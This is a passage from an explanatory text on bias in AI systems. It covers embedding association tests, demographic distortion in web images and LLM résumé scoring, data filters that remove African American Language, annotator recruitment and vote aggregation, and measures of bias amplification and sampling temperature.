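| moth | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| flea | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.05, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the six scores is 0.138, so the effect size is about 1.4. Six words can form two sets of three in 20 ways. Only one of these, which swaps moth and daisy, gives a larger difference, so the *p*-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

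In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a draft of the same work, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) measured associations in an embedding built from 840 billion words and word fragments of web text. The names of flowers were closer to pleasant words than the names of insects were (effect size 1.50), and names common among White Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans (1.41). Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words (1.81). Nobody had labelled the text, so the results showed that a system can pick up stereotypes from ordinary writing alone.

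The same kind of measurement also picked up accurate information about employment. Across 50 occupations, the association between a job's name and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in American labour statistics for 2015. The text therefore contained facts about employment as well as prejudice about names, and the calculation can't distinguish between them. The correlation also can't rule out exaggeration, because it would still be 0.90 if the embedding doubled every gap between men's jobs and women's jobs.

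*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) objects that the test's word lists are usually small and that many studies include no neutral words for comparison. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the test mixes the prejudices people state openly with those they don't, although the psychological test it is based on was meant to isolate the second. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues themselves warned against comparing their effect sizes with those from human subjects, because the "subjects" in their test are words. The effect size can also make a tiny difference look large, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. If every flower scored 0.001 and every insect −0.001, the effect size would be 2, the maximum. Anyone using the test should also publish the raw difference and repeat the test with other word lists.

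### Past decisions stored as facts

Arrest records and hospital accounts can reflect past decisions even when they contain no errors. A study of age shows that the same is true of photographs.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. They searched Google for 3,495 social roles, from doctor to neighbour, and had three people judge the sex and age of each face. Women looked younger than men, and celebrities' true ages, where known, showed that this was not the raters' error. The women were on average 6.5 years younger on IMDb, 3.3 on Wikipedia and 5.4 in Google's images. The researchers think hiring bias in entertainment is probably part of the reason. If so, a model trained on these images learns to associate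 women with youth partly because of whom the industry hires.

Census figures show no systematic age difference between women and men in the American workforce as a whole. The researchers couldn't get census data by age and sex for single occupations, so they compared whole industries. In sales, production and service work, women were older than men in every census year examined, but in Google's images the men were older. The age gap in the images was wider for jobs with more prestige or higher pay, though these correlations were weak, at about 0.1.

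The text showed much the same pattern. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, roles associated with men were also associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed similar associations.

In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o mini, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Most requests gave the applicant a man's or a woman's name, with the two sets of names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience than those with men's names. ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and although young women scored higher than young men, each extra year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's. Across 30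 years, that difference comes to just over a point, which could still change a ranking when most scores are in the 90s.

Only the first half of the experiment is a paired test, because nothing but the name changed. In the second half, ChatGPT scored résumés that already differed in content, and some older men may have had better ones. Neither half can show how much of the bias came from internet text and how much from OpenAI's later training.

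A designer can find such decisions in a table of records by going through it column by column and asking who decided each value, and what the table would contain if they had decided otherwise. For example, a bank knows who repaid a loan only among the people it lent to. If it refused most applicants from one district, the few it accepted were probably unusual, so their repayments are little help in predicting whether their neighbours would repay. The designer can look for an independent measurement, as the researchers did with patients' illnesses in the hospital study, or at least mark the refused cases as unknown, because marking them as failures to repay would train the model to treat the bank's past opinion as evidence.

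### What the filters remove

Web text contains a lot of rubbish, so developers filter it before training. Some filters apply simple rules, such as a minimum length or a list of banned words. Others are small models trained to pick out pages that resemble a sample their designers considered good, often Wikipedia.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied whose web pages filters remove, using pages on which people describe themselves. They collected these from 10.3 million English-language websites, paired each with another page from the same site, and ran ten filters on the pages. One widely copied set of rules removed 16% of the pages by counsellors, 38% by illustrators and 42% by jewellery designers. The topics that lost the most had many product lists and pictures. Removal rates differed less between regions, from 26% in northern Europe to 31% in eastern Asia. Filters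 meant to keep only English pages also removed some English pages from countries where English isn't the main language, because they are built on the assumption that a page has only one language.

Model-based filters can be sensitive to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles, and a popular filter for educational content would have switched from rejecting to accepting about 7% of them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which filters trained on Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit favoured text from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

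Filters can also favor one dialect over another. African American Language, or AAL, is a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans use. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove AAL than the mainstream English associated with White Americans. Resemblance to Wikipedia can't be the whole explanation, because two of the other three filters had been trained on Wikipedia.

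Lists of banned words are blunter. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested a list of sexual terms that the makers of C4, a well-known collection of web text, had used. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the list caught 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men, and 77% of those mentioning transgender people compared with 49% for others. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences in a sample of 500. That figure probably overstates how much acceptable text the filters remove, since the sample deliberately included extra cases on which the automated systems disagreed.

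Other languages need their own settings. A rule about average word length that suits English will work badly in Finnish, where words are longer. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual collection, therefore adjusted several of its English rules for each language. *propella-1* (2026) compared six languages and concluded that a single quality threshold may be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

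A filter that excludes people may raise test scores, which gives developers a reason to keep it. *FineVision* (2025) cites a study in which keeping only English image captions improved results on tests centred on the West but worsened performance for poorly represented social and economic groups. The safest practice is to run each filter on text from known groups, compare the removal rates, and save the removed text so that someone can read it.

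### A worked check: African American Language in C4

Deas and colleagues published enough figures to check how much AAL C4 contains. Their classifier, a program that estimates which group's English a text resembles, marked 280,604 of C4's roughly 365 million documents as AAL, or 0.077%. In the 2020 US census, 12.4% of residents gave Black as their only race. Taken at face value, that share is about 160 times the share of AAL documents in C4.

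The uncertainty in the 0.077% figure comes from the classifier's mistakes. The researchers ran the classifier on the whole collection, so there is no sampling error. Three native speakers of AAL checked a sample and found features of AAL in 45% of the documents the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Weighting each band by its size gives an overall accuracy of 42% for documents above 0.5. With 1,054 texts rated in all, chance alone makes the 42% uncertain by at least about three percentage points.

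| Method of counting | AAL documents | Share of C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every document the classifier marked | 280,604 | 0.077% |
| The same, if 42% are correct | about 118,000 | 0.032% |
| Only those above 0.5, corrected | about 25,000 | 0.007% |

The range is wide, and the true figure could be higher than the top estimate because nobody searched for AAL that the classifier had missed. All three estimates are far below 12.4%.

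One cause of the low share of African American Language (AAL) in C4 is the list of banned words used to filter it. Before this filtering, the collection had about 395 million documents, of which the classifier marked 447,032 as AAL. The list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those marked as AAL. Some of this was intended, since the raters found fewer offensive or stereotyped texts after filtering. Even without the list, documents marked as AAL would have made up only 0.11% of the collection.

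The check can't show that Black writers are missing from C4. The census counts people, while the classifier detects AAL, which many Black Americans don't use or don't use on a business website. If Black Americans wrote 12.4% of the documents and used AAL in one out of every 160 of those, AAL documents would make up about 0.077% of C4. C4 also includes English from outside the United States, so the census may be the wrong comparison.

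The totals also don't measure the quality of the AAL. The raters thought 51% of the texts with AAL features in the filtered collection were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. Training on a larger share of such text could make a model's representation of how people speak less accurate. The right amount of AAL also depends on what the model is for. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, so a developer might reasonably want a model that understands AAL without writing it.

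## Collecting judgments from annotators

Developers rely on annotators for judgments that no existing text contains, such as whether a post is offensive or which of two answers is better. Annotators often disagree. Suppose five people read a harmless joke in African American Language (AAL) and three call it offensive. This result has four possible causes, which need different remedies.

- Random error: someone was tired or clicked the wrong button, and would answer differently tomorrow. Asking more people helps, because such mistakes tend to cancel out.
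- Shared prejudice: most people in the pool misread the dialect in the same way. More people from the same pool will repeat the mistake.
- The instructions: the question left out who was speaking, or used a word such as "toxic" that each annotator understood differently. The developer needs to rewrite the question.
- Honest disagreement: the annotators understood both the joke and the question, and they still differ about what is offensive. There is no error to remove, so somebody has to decide whose view counts.

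A three-to-two vote looks the same whichever of these produced it. How the developer recruits and instructs annotators, how many it uses and how it counts their votes affect how much of each ends up in the training data.

### What the answers are for

Before recruiting annotators, a developer has to know why their answers should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training.) In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can overrule them freely. In the evidence role, annotators know something the designers don't, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, annotators have some right to decide, as a representative sample of the public,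 so their answers carry weight even if the designers disagree.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' answers | Majority vote |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | See whether annotators agree | Usually majority vote |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement, since the community may be divided | Keep the share who gave each answer |
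| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement, nor by the designers' answers | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

All three roles occur in practice. InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI built in 2022, is an example of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't screen them for agreement, which Coyne classes as evidence. A method called jury learning comes closest to authority, because it requires the developer to state which groups should decide and in what proportions.

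Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of collecting judgments. If a company recruits a varied panel to learn what the public finds offensive, then drops the members who disagree with its staff, the expensive panel only reproduces the staff's opinion, yet the company can still tell critics that the public decided. Coyne therefore recommends separate procedures for separate questions: extension for an assistant's tone of voice, evidence for the accuracy of a medicine's dosage or for what a community finds offensive, and authority for whether the assistant should take sides in political controversies.

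Authority is the hardest of these to reconcile with how companies work, since the company writes the questions and can ignore the answers. Coyne replies that organisations can hand over decisions and then not interfere, as governments do with independent agencies. That seems right, but the company has to commit to accepting the result, or the process is only a survey.

### Whom to recruit

Early research suggested that annotators' beliefs strongly affect their ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They also tended to rate posts in AAL as more racist, but that correlation was only 0.09. Black and White annotators didn't differ significantly in how offensive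 they found the AAL posts. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative annotators found the AAL posts somewhat more offensive than liberal annotators did.

Later work suggested that demographics matter much less. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 annotators had rated texts for offensiveness, politeness, safety, intimacy or sentiment. The researchers trained a language model to predict each person's ratings from the text. Adding the annotator's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions a little, while adding an ID number for each annotator improved them far more. For annotators absent from the training data, the demographic details barely helped. Even the small gain came mainly from people with a unique combination of traits, which let the model identify them and learn how they label as individuals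 rather than as members of a group. The paper also cites earlier work in which annotators' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in labels.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three language models' labels with those of human annotators on four datasets. The estimated chance that a model agreed with an annotator was between 46% and 55% for every demographic group. The amount of disagreement among annotators about a text predicted the models' agreement with them far better than their demographics did, and the groups the models agreed with most changed from one dataset to the next. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants to use a model as an annotator, but it doesn't show that human groups label alike, because a model can agree equally often with two groups that disagree with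 each other. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2025) found that telling a model to answer as a person of a given gender, race or age does change its labels. That result shows what the model associates with those groups, so it doesn't settle whether the groups themselves label differently.

Other studies of human annotators still find differences between groups. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) traces polarised labels for toxicity and hate speech to annotators' ethnicity and gender in most of the datasets it examines. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in labels for sexism to the tweets and 8% to demographics and everything else. Yet in the same data, the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator.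 If a White annotator had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, a Black annotator's chance would be about 85%.

An annotator's group can have a small effect on labels on average but a large effect on particular items. Suppose two groups of annotators label 1,000 posts. On 900 of them, everyone has a 30% chance of saying "offensive". The other 100 posts concern race, and on those the chance is 80% in group A and 40% in group B. Over all 1,000 posts, group A says "offensive" 35% of the time and group B 31%, so group membership explains only about 0.2% of the variation in labels. But a majority of five people from group A would call one of the race-related posts offensive 94% of the time, compared with 32% for a majority of five from group B.

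The choice of texts probably accounts for much of the conflict between the findings. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that Sap's team chose posts about race, whereas most of the texts in their own five datasets had no particular connection to any annotator's identity. Demographics are also a crude substitute for beliefs, which the 2025 experiment didn't include. In *Who and What?* (2026), the only annotator characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings in every division of the data were attitudes to the specific post, namely whether the annotator thought it was fine to see and whether they thought it should be removed. That explains less than it seems to, because wanting a post removed is nearly the same as judging it toxic.

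Outsiders can rate a post about a group as either more or less harmful than the group's members do. According to *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but they more often overestimated the harm in content about women, LGBTQ people and Jewish people. A developer therefore can't correct outsiders' ratings by raising or lowering them all.

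A pool of annotators that mirrors the population doesn't solve the problem either. If 12.4% of annotators are Black, as in the US census, slightly more than half of randomly chosen panels of five will have no Black member. It makes more sense to send posts about a group to people who belong to it, and posts in a dialect to people who know the dialect. Since Black and White annotators rated the AAL posts about equally, knowledge of the dialect may be a better criterion than race, although only five of the 15 posts in that study were in AAL.

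### What to tell them

Changing the instructions can change the labels even when the annotators stay the same. The best-known evidence comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which studied two widely used collections of tweets that annotators had marked as offensive, abusive or harmless. A classifier trained on one of them wrongly flagged 46.3% of the tweets in African American Language that annotators had not marked as offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in the English associated with White Americans.

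The researchers then took 1,351 tweets from these collections and had new annotators judge them, five for each tweet under each set of instructions. One group saw only the text. Another also learned which dialect the tweet was probably in, and a third had instructions to consider the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in AAL:

| What annotators had to go on | "Could be offensive to anyone" | "Offensive to you" |
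|---|---|---|
| The text alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The text and its dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The text and the author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except for the 23.2% figure. A few lines of instruction removed more than a quarter of the "offensive to anyone" labels. This doesn't prove that the lower figures are right. The extra information may have helped annotators understand the tweets, or it may have made them anxious not to seem prejudiced, as the researchers acknowledge. Their wider case for calling the datasets biased also depends on their stated assumption that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

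The two columns show how much annotators' answers depend on whose standard the question invokes. Annotators who saw only the text said "yes" about 16 percentage points more often when they had to imagine someone else's reaction. Coyne argues that the wording should match the role of the answer. Annotators asked "Which best fits company policy?" are extending a policy, those asked "Would most people find this offensive?" are giving evidence about a community, and those asked "Should the system be able to produce this?" are deciding for themselves. InstructGPT's instructions asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear by whose standard. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why annotators disagree so often.

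### Questions that annotators can't answer

Annotators usually have to answer every question, even when they have no basis for an answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for signs of this in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. Some people scored the same exchange more than once, and one gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 of these, the exchange gave people nothing to have a preference about.

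Lack of expertise causes similar problems. In PluriHarms, a dataset of 100 people's ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various requests, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical terms. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, one person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. Few people know what adjusting the boron level does to a reactor, so they presumably judge a request by how alarming it sounds. Recruiting more annotators without that knowledge wouldn't help, but recruiting a nuclear engineer might.

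Even experts can't answer some questions, because the material they are shown doesn't contain the answer. Whether a word is a slur or a greeting can depend on who is speaking to whom. A patient can say whether a health assistant's reply is comforting, but not whether following it will turn out well. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering annotators an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option and tracking how often they use it. If many people decline to answer a question, it probably needs to be rewritten, given to different annotators, or replaced with a measurement of the outcome.

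### How many people to ask about each item

The usual remedy for disagreement is to have several people label each item and take the majority answer. Suppose that each of five annotators has a 70% chance of labelling a post correctly, independently of the others. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right. Three can be right in 10 ways, four in five ways and all five in one way, so the probability is

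10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

A panel of five is therefore right about 84% of the time. The same calculation for 25 annotators gives 98%.

By the same arithmetic, if each annotator has a 70% chance of calling a harmless post in dialect offensive, the majority calls it offensive 84% of the time with five annotators and 98% of the time with 25. Voting removes individual error but amplifies a shared prejudice. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that adding voters makes the majority more reliable if each voter is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less often than that.

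A developer who looks only at overall accuracy will see voting as a clear success. The results below assume that one post in ten is a harmless dialect post of this kind.

| Annotators per post | Other posts labelled correctly | Dialect posts labelled correctly | All posts labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 77% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% | 89% |

Measuring agreement won't reveal the problem either, because larger panels agree more often even as their labels for dialect posts become less accurate. Two individual annotators would give a dialect post the same label 58% of the time, and two separate panels of 25 would do so 97% of the time.

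In practice, annotators' errors also aren't independent, so extra labels usually help less than the formula predicts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that pooling labels recovers a preference only if every label is a noisy sample of the same stable preference. If a confusing guideline leads everyone to misread the same posts, 25 annotators will be barely better than one. A developer with money for more labels should first find out how much of the error is random, then spend the remaining money on different people or better instructions.

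### How a model can beat its teachers

Voting helps explain how a model can outperform everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1000, and another only on games between players rated up to 1300. Both models played at a rating of about 1500. The researchers gave them no rewards for good moves and didn't tell them the rules.

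In a given position, perhaps 40% of weak players find the best move, while the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that copies the players in proportion will find the best move 40% of the time. If it always plays the most common move, in effect taking a vote among the players, it will find the best one every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model that copies in proportion can never beat the best player it learned from, because its results are an average of the players' results. Their chess models surpassed the players only when set to choose the most likely move almost every time. This setting raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions, which fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder.

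If 60% of the players fall into the same trap, however, a model that plays the most common move will fall into it every time. A third chess model, trained on games between players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. The researchers found less variety in the moves of its training data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 can't be explained this way. The players rated 1500 shared the same gaps in understanding.

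A model trained on labels from many annotators may likewise be better than any of them at spotting real abuse, because their individual mistakes cancel out. It may also be more likely than any of them to flag a harmless joke in AAL. Zhang and colleagues say the effect they describe is not evidence that models can find solutions beyond those of human experts. Models can go further when an automatic check supplies the reward, but no such check exists for whether a joke is offensive.

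### Finding out why annotators disagree

Because different causes need different remedies, a small trial is worth running before paying for the full set of labels. Four additions to an ordinary labelling job will distinguish most of the causes.

1. Give people some of the same items twice. If their answers change, they are making random errors or have no opinion.
2. Assign two versions of the question at random. If the answers differ on average between versions, the wording is responsible.
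3. Have people who know the dialect or subject label a sample. If the ordinary annotators agree with one another but differ from this group in one direction, they probably share a prejudice or a gap in their knowledge.
4. Interview some of the people who still disagree. They may have understood a word like "helpful" differently, in which case the instructions need work. If they understood it in the same way, the disagreement is honest.

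Repeating items to check an annotator's consistency is cheap. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 job. They suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and using 15 to 20 repeats to judge one person. They also tested whether developers could screen applicants instead, but found no demographic or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well enough to be useful.

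Many developers discard annotators who seem unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues show that this can change the labels substantially. In PluriHarms, they measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, relative to a random selection of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. The researchers then drew five annotators at a time and took their majority verdict on whether a request was harmful. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of requests. Their detailed results instead give counts of 17 changed verdicts when only consistent annotators voted and 11 when only inconsistent ones did, both compared with drawing from everyone.

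If the less consistent annotators are unreliable, their errors make the labels more permissive rather than cancelling out. But some of the annotators who counted as inconsistent may have been more discerning. Requests on the same theme can differ in how dangerous they are, and a careful annotator who notices this will give more varied ratings than one who marks everything to do with self-harm as dangerous. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the less consistent annotators would produce a better model. Repeated items are a safer test of consistency, because an annotator's ratings of the same item should barely vary.

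Consistent annotators can still be prejudiced. Someone who always mistakes AAL for rudeness will give the same label each time an item is repeated, so a developer who keeps only the most consistent annotators may end up with a larger share of such people.

### Combining the answers

Once a developer knows why annotators disagree, the way to combine their answers depends mostly on what the answers are used for. A majority vote is reasonable for a factual question on which each annotator is more often right than wrong. It also suits extension, because the target is the designers' view and the designers can check a sample of the results themselves.

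A developer who wants evidence about a community's views should keep the share of annotators who chose each label. If three in five find a joke offensive, a label of "60% offensive" records the split, whereas a majority vote gives the joke the same label as a unanimous verdict would. Keeping the shares doesn't remove prejudice, since a harmless post that 70% of annotators misread as offensive will still go into the data as 70% offensive. But it avoids labeling the post as certainly offensive, at least until a later step picks the most likely answer.

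Authority raises a harder question about minorities. People accept losing a vote partly because they expect to win others. Speakers of AAL may be in the majority on most posts and still lose on nearly every post in their own dialect, where the result matters most to them. Coyne allows for giving some groups' answers extra weight in such cases, but the weights still have to be chosen, whether by the designers, on the basis of evidence or by a representative panel.

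Whatever rule they choose, developers should store each annotator's individual answers under an anonymous ID, along with the exact instructions. The majority verdict alone doesn't show whether the vote was five to nothing or three to two, or who was in the minority. Orlikowski and colleagues found that models trained with annotator IDs were better at predicting how opinion would divide on contested texts. The stored answers also let a developer change the rule later without paying for new labels.

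## Measuring how much bias training adds

After training a model, the developer can check whether it has copied the biases in its data or enlarged them. Bias amplification is the bias in the model's outputs minus the bias in its training data, so it is negative when the model reduces that bias. The result depends heavily on which outputs and which part of the data are compared. In one well-known case, the measured amplification shrank by about two-thirds when researchers changed the comparison.

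### Counting men and women

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained models on two collections of photographs, imSitu and COCO. The labels in imSitu give the activity in each photograph and who is doing it, and the researchers kept 212 activities that people do. In COCO, they took people's sex from the captions and looked at 66 kinds of object.

Their bias score for an activity is one sex's share of the agents:

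*b*(cooking, woman) = cooking photographs with a woman as agent ÷ cooking photographs with a woman or a man as agent.

In the training photographs this was 0.66. The trained model then labelled new photographs from the same source, and women were the agents in 84% of those it labelled as cooking. The bias had grown by 0.18, or 18 percentage points. Two other activities changed in a similar way:

| Activity | Sex with the larger share | Share in training data | Share in predictions | Increase |
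|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Women | 66% | 84% | 18 points |
| Serving | Women | 60% | 88% | 28 points |
| Tuning | Men | 88% | 100% | 12 points |

To get one figure for a whole model, Zhao and colleagues took the sex with more than half of the training photographs for each activity and averaged the change in its share:

mean amplification = (1/*N*) × Σ (share in predictions − share in training data),

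where *N* is the number of activities. The three in the table average 0.194. Over all the imSitu activities the average was only 0.050, and fewer than half of them showed any increase. For COCO's objects the average was 0.036, and about two-thirds showed an increase. Strong biases grew most. Where one sex had at least 70% of the training photographs, its share rose by 7.2 points on average in imSitu and 8.1 in COCO.

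The researchers also tried to remove the excess without retraining the model. Their method requires men's share of the predictions for each activity to come within five points of their share in the training data. It labels a whole batch of photographs and counts the results. If women turn up as cooks too often, it subtracts a penalty *λ* from the score of "woman cooking" in every photograph, then labels the batch again. After each round it updates the penalty by the rule

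*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + 0.1 × excess),

and it stops when every activity is within its limits or after 100 rounds. These were the results on the final test photographs, where amplification before the repair differed slightly from the averages above:

| Collection | Amplification before | Amplification after | Performance before | Performance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu | 0.042 | 0.025 | 24.14% | 24.01% |
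| COCO | 0.040 | 0.021 | 45.40% | 45.38% |

The repair removed 40 to 48% of the average amplification with almost no loss in performance. It helped less with cooking, where men's share of the agents rose from 16% to 20%, still well below the 33% in the training data.

### Which way the bias runs

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, re-examined the COCO predictions and found that this score could get the direction of a bias wrong. Men appear in 56% of the photographs with ovens, so the score links ovens with men. But men appear in about 71% of the photographs overall, so ovens are actually linked with women. The model exaggerated that link, cutting men's share of the oven photographs by ten points, and the score recorded this as a reduction in bias.

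The score also doesn't distinguish between two errors. Men's share of the keyboard photographs rose from 70% to 83% in the model's predictions, either because the model wrongly predicted keyboards in photographs of men or because it wrongly predicted men in photographs with keyboards. Comparing the predictions with the true labels showed that the model predicted "man" for 78% of the photographs that contained a keyboard, instead of 70%, but predicted a keyboard less often than it should have when the photograph contained a man. So the part that needed fixing was the one that recognises sex.

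Wang and Russakovsky therefore measure the two directions separately. For women and painting, they calculate

- from group to task: Δ = P(model says "painting" | woman) − P(painting | woman)
- from task to group: Δ = P(model says "woman" | painting) − P(woman | painting)

The vertical bar means "given". If women and painting occur together more often than by chance (P(woman and painting) > P(woman) × P(painting)), Δ keeps its sign. Otherwise its sign changes, because making a rare combination rarer also strengthens a stereotype. The final score is the average over all groups and tasks.

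Suppose a collection has 40 women, 30 of them painting, and 40 men, 10 of them painting. A model labels 36 of the women and 8 of the men as painting. For women, Δ is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. For men, it is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, which becomes +0.05 when the sign changes. Amplification from group to task is the average of these two values, 0.10.

The new measure corrected a misleading result when the researchers trained models on photographs with the people covered up. The older score rose from 0.010 to 0.019, as though hiding people's sex had made the model more biased. By the new measure, amplification from sex to object fell to just below zero, while amplification from object to sex rose from 0.027 to 0.049 because the model had only the objects left to guess from. Few products need to predict sex, and developers can eliminate amplification from object to sex by leaving that prediction out.

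Most of the average amplification in COCO arose because the model predicted men too often. It labelled 75.6% of the photographs as containing men, when only 71.2% did. Since 87% of the objects already leaned towards men, these extra predictions raised the score of nearly every object. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold for "man" until the totals matched, the older score fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The constraint-based repair had only reduced it to 0.021.

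An average near zero can still hide amplification for individual objects. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) warns that measures which add positive and negative scores together can make it seem that little or no amplification has occurred. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *Making Bias Amplification in Balanced Datasets Directional and Interpretable*, point out that measures based on how often a group and a task occur together fail when the data are balanced. Suppose half the women and half the men in a collection are painting, and a model predicts that 70% of the women and 30% of the men are. Neither sex is paired with painting more often than chance in the data, so the directional formula reverses the sign of both changes and gives (−0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0, even though the model has created a 40-point gap. Publishing the figure for each pair of group and task as well as the average solves both problems.

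Using this measure also means treating the data as correct. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in COMPAS's risk predictions, but a large racial gap in false positive rates. This doesn't conflict with Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's finding, because the widening they reported was between COMPAS and a copy of it. Where no correct answer exists, the result depends on what the model is compared with. For a model that fills in missing words, amplification from occupation to pronoun was 0.137 measured against equal numbers of "he" and "she", 0.037 against Wikipedia, and −0.125 against American employment figures. Only the Wikipedia figure resembles amplification as defined here, because Wikipedia was part of the training data.

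### Choosing the likeliest answer

Classifiers usually return the likeliest answer, but this kind of sharpening turns a learned 30% into 0% only when the model has no other information. A photograph normally provides some, so the model falls back on the majority answer only in doubtful cases. Suppose a model recognises the cook's sex perfectly in 47% of cooking photographs and can't tell in the rest. If it answers "woman" whenever it can't tell, women will make up 0.47 × 66% + 53% = 84% of its answers, the figure Zhao and colleagues found. The real errors were surely less tidy, but the example shows why better recognition should reduce amplification, and why a model that is always right has none.

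Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the standard formula. The model assigns every possible next word *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the probability of choosing it is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over all the words. At *T* = 1 the model uses the probabilities it learned. Any other temperature raises the odds between two words to the power 1/*T*. Odds of 30 to 70 at *T* = 0.5 become 30² to 70², or 900 to 4,900, so the less likely word gets 900/5,800 = 16%. By coincidence, that is about what a vote among five draws gives.

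| Temperature | Share of the option with a learned probability of 30% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 3% |
| Close to 0 | 0% |

Another common setting, top-*p*, keeps only the most likely words, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.9, a group with a learned share of 8% never appears in the output.

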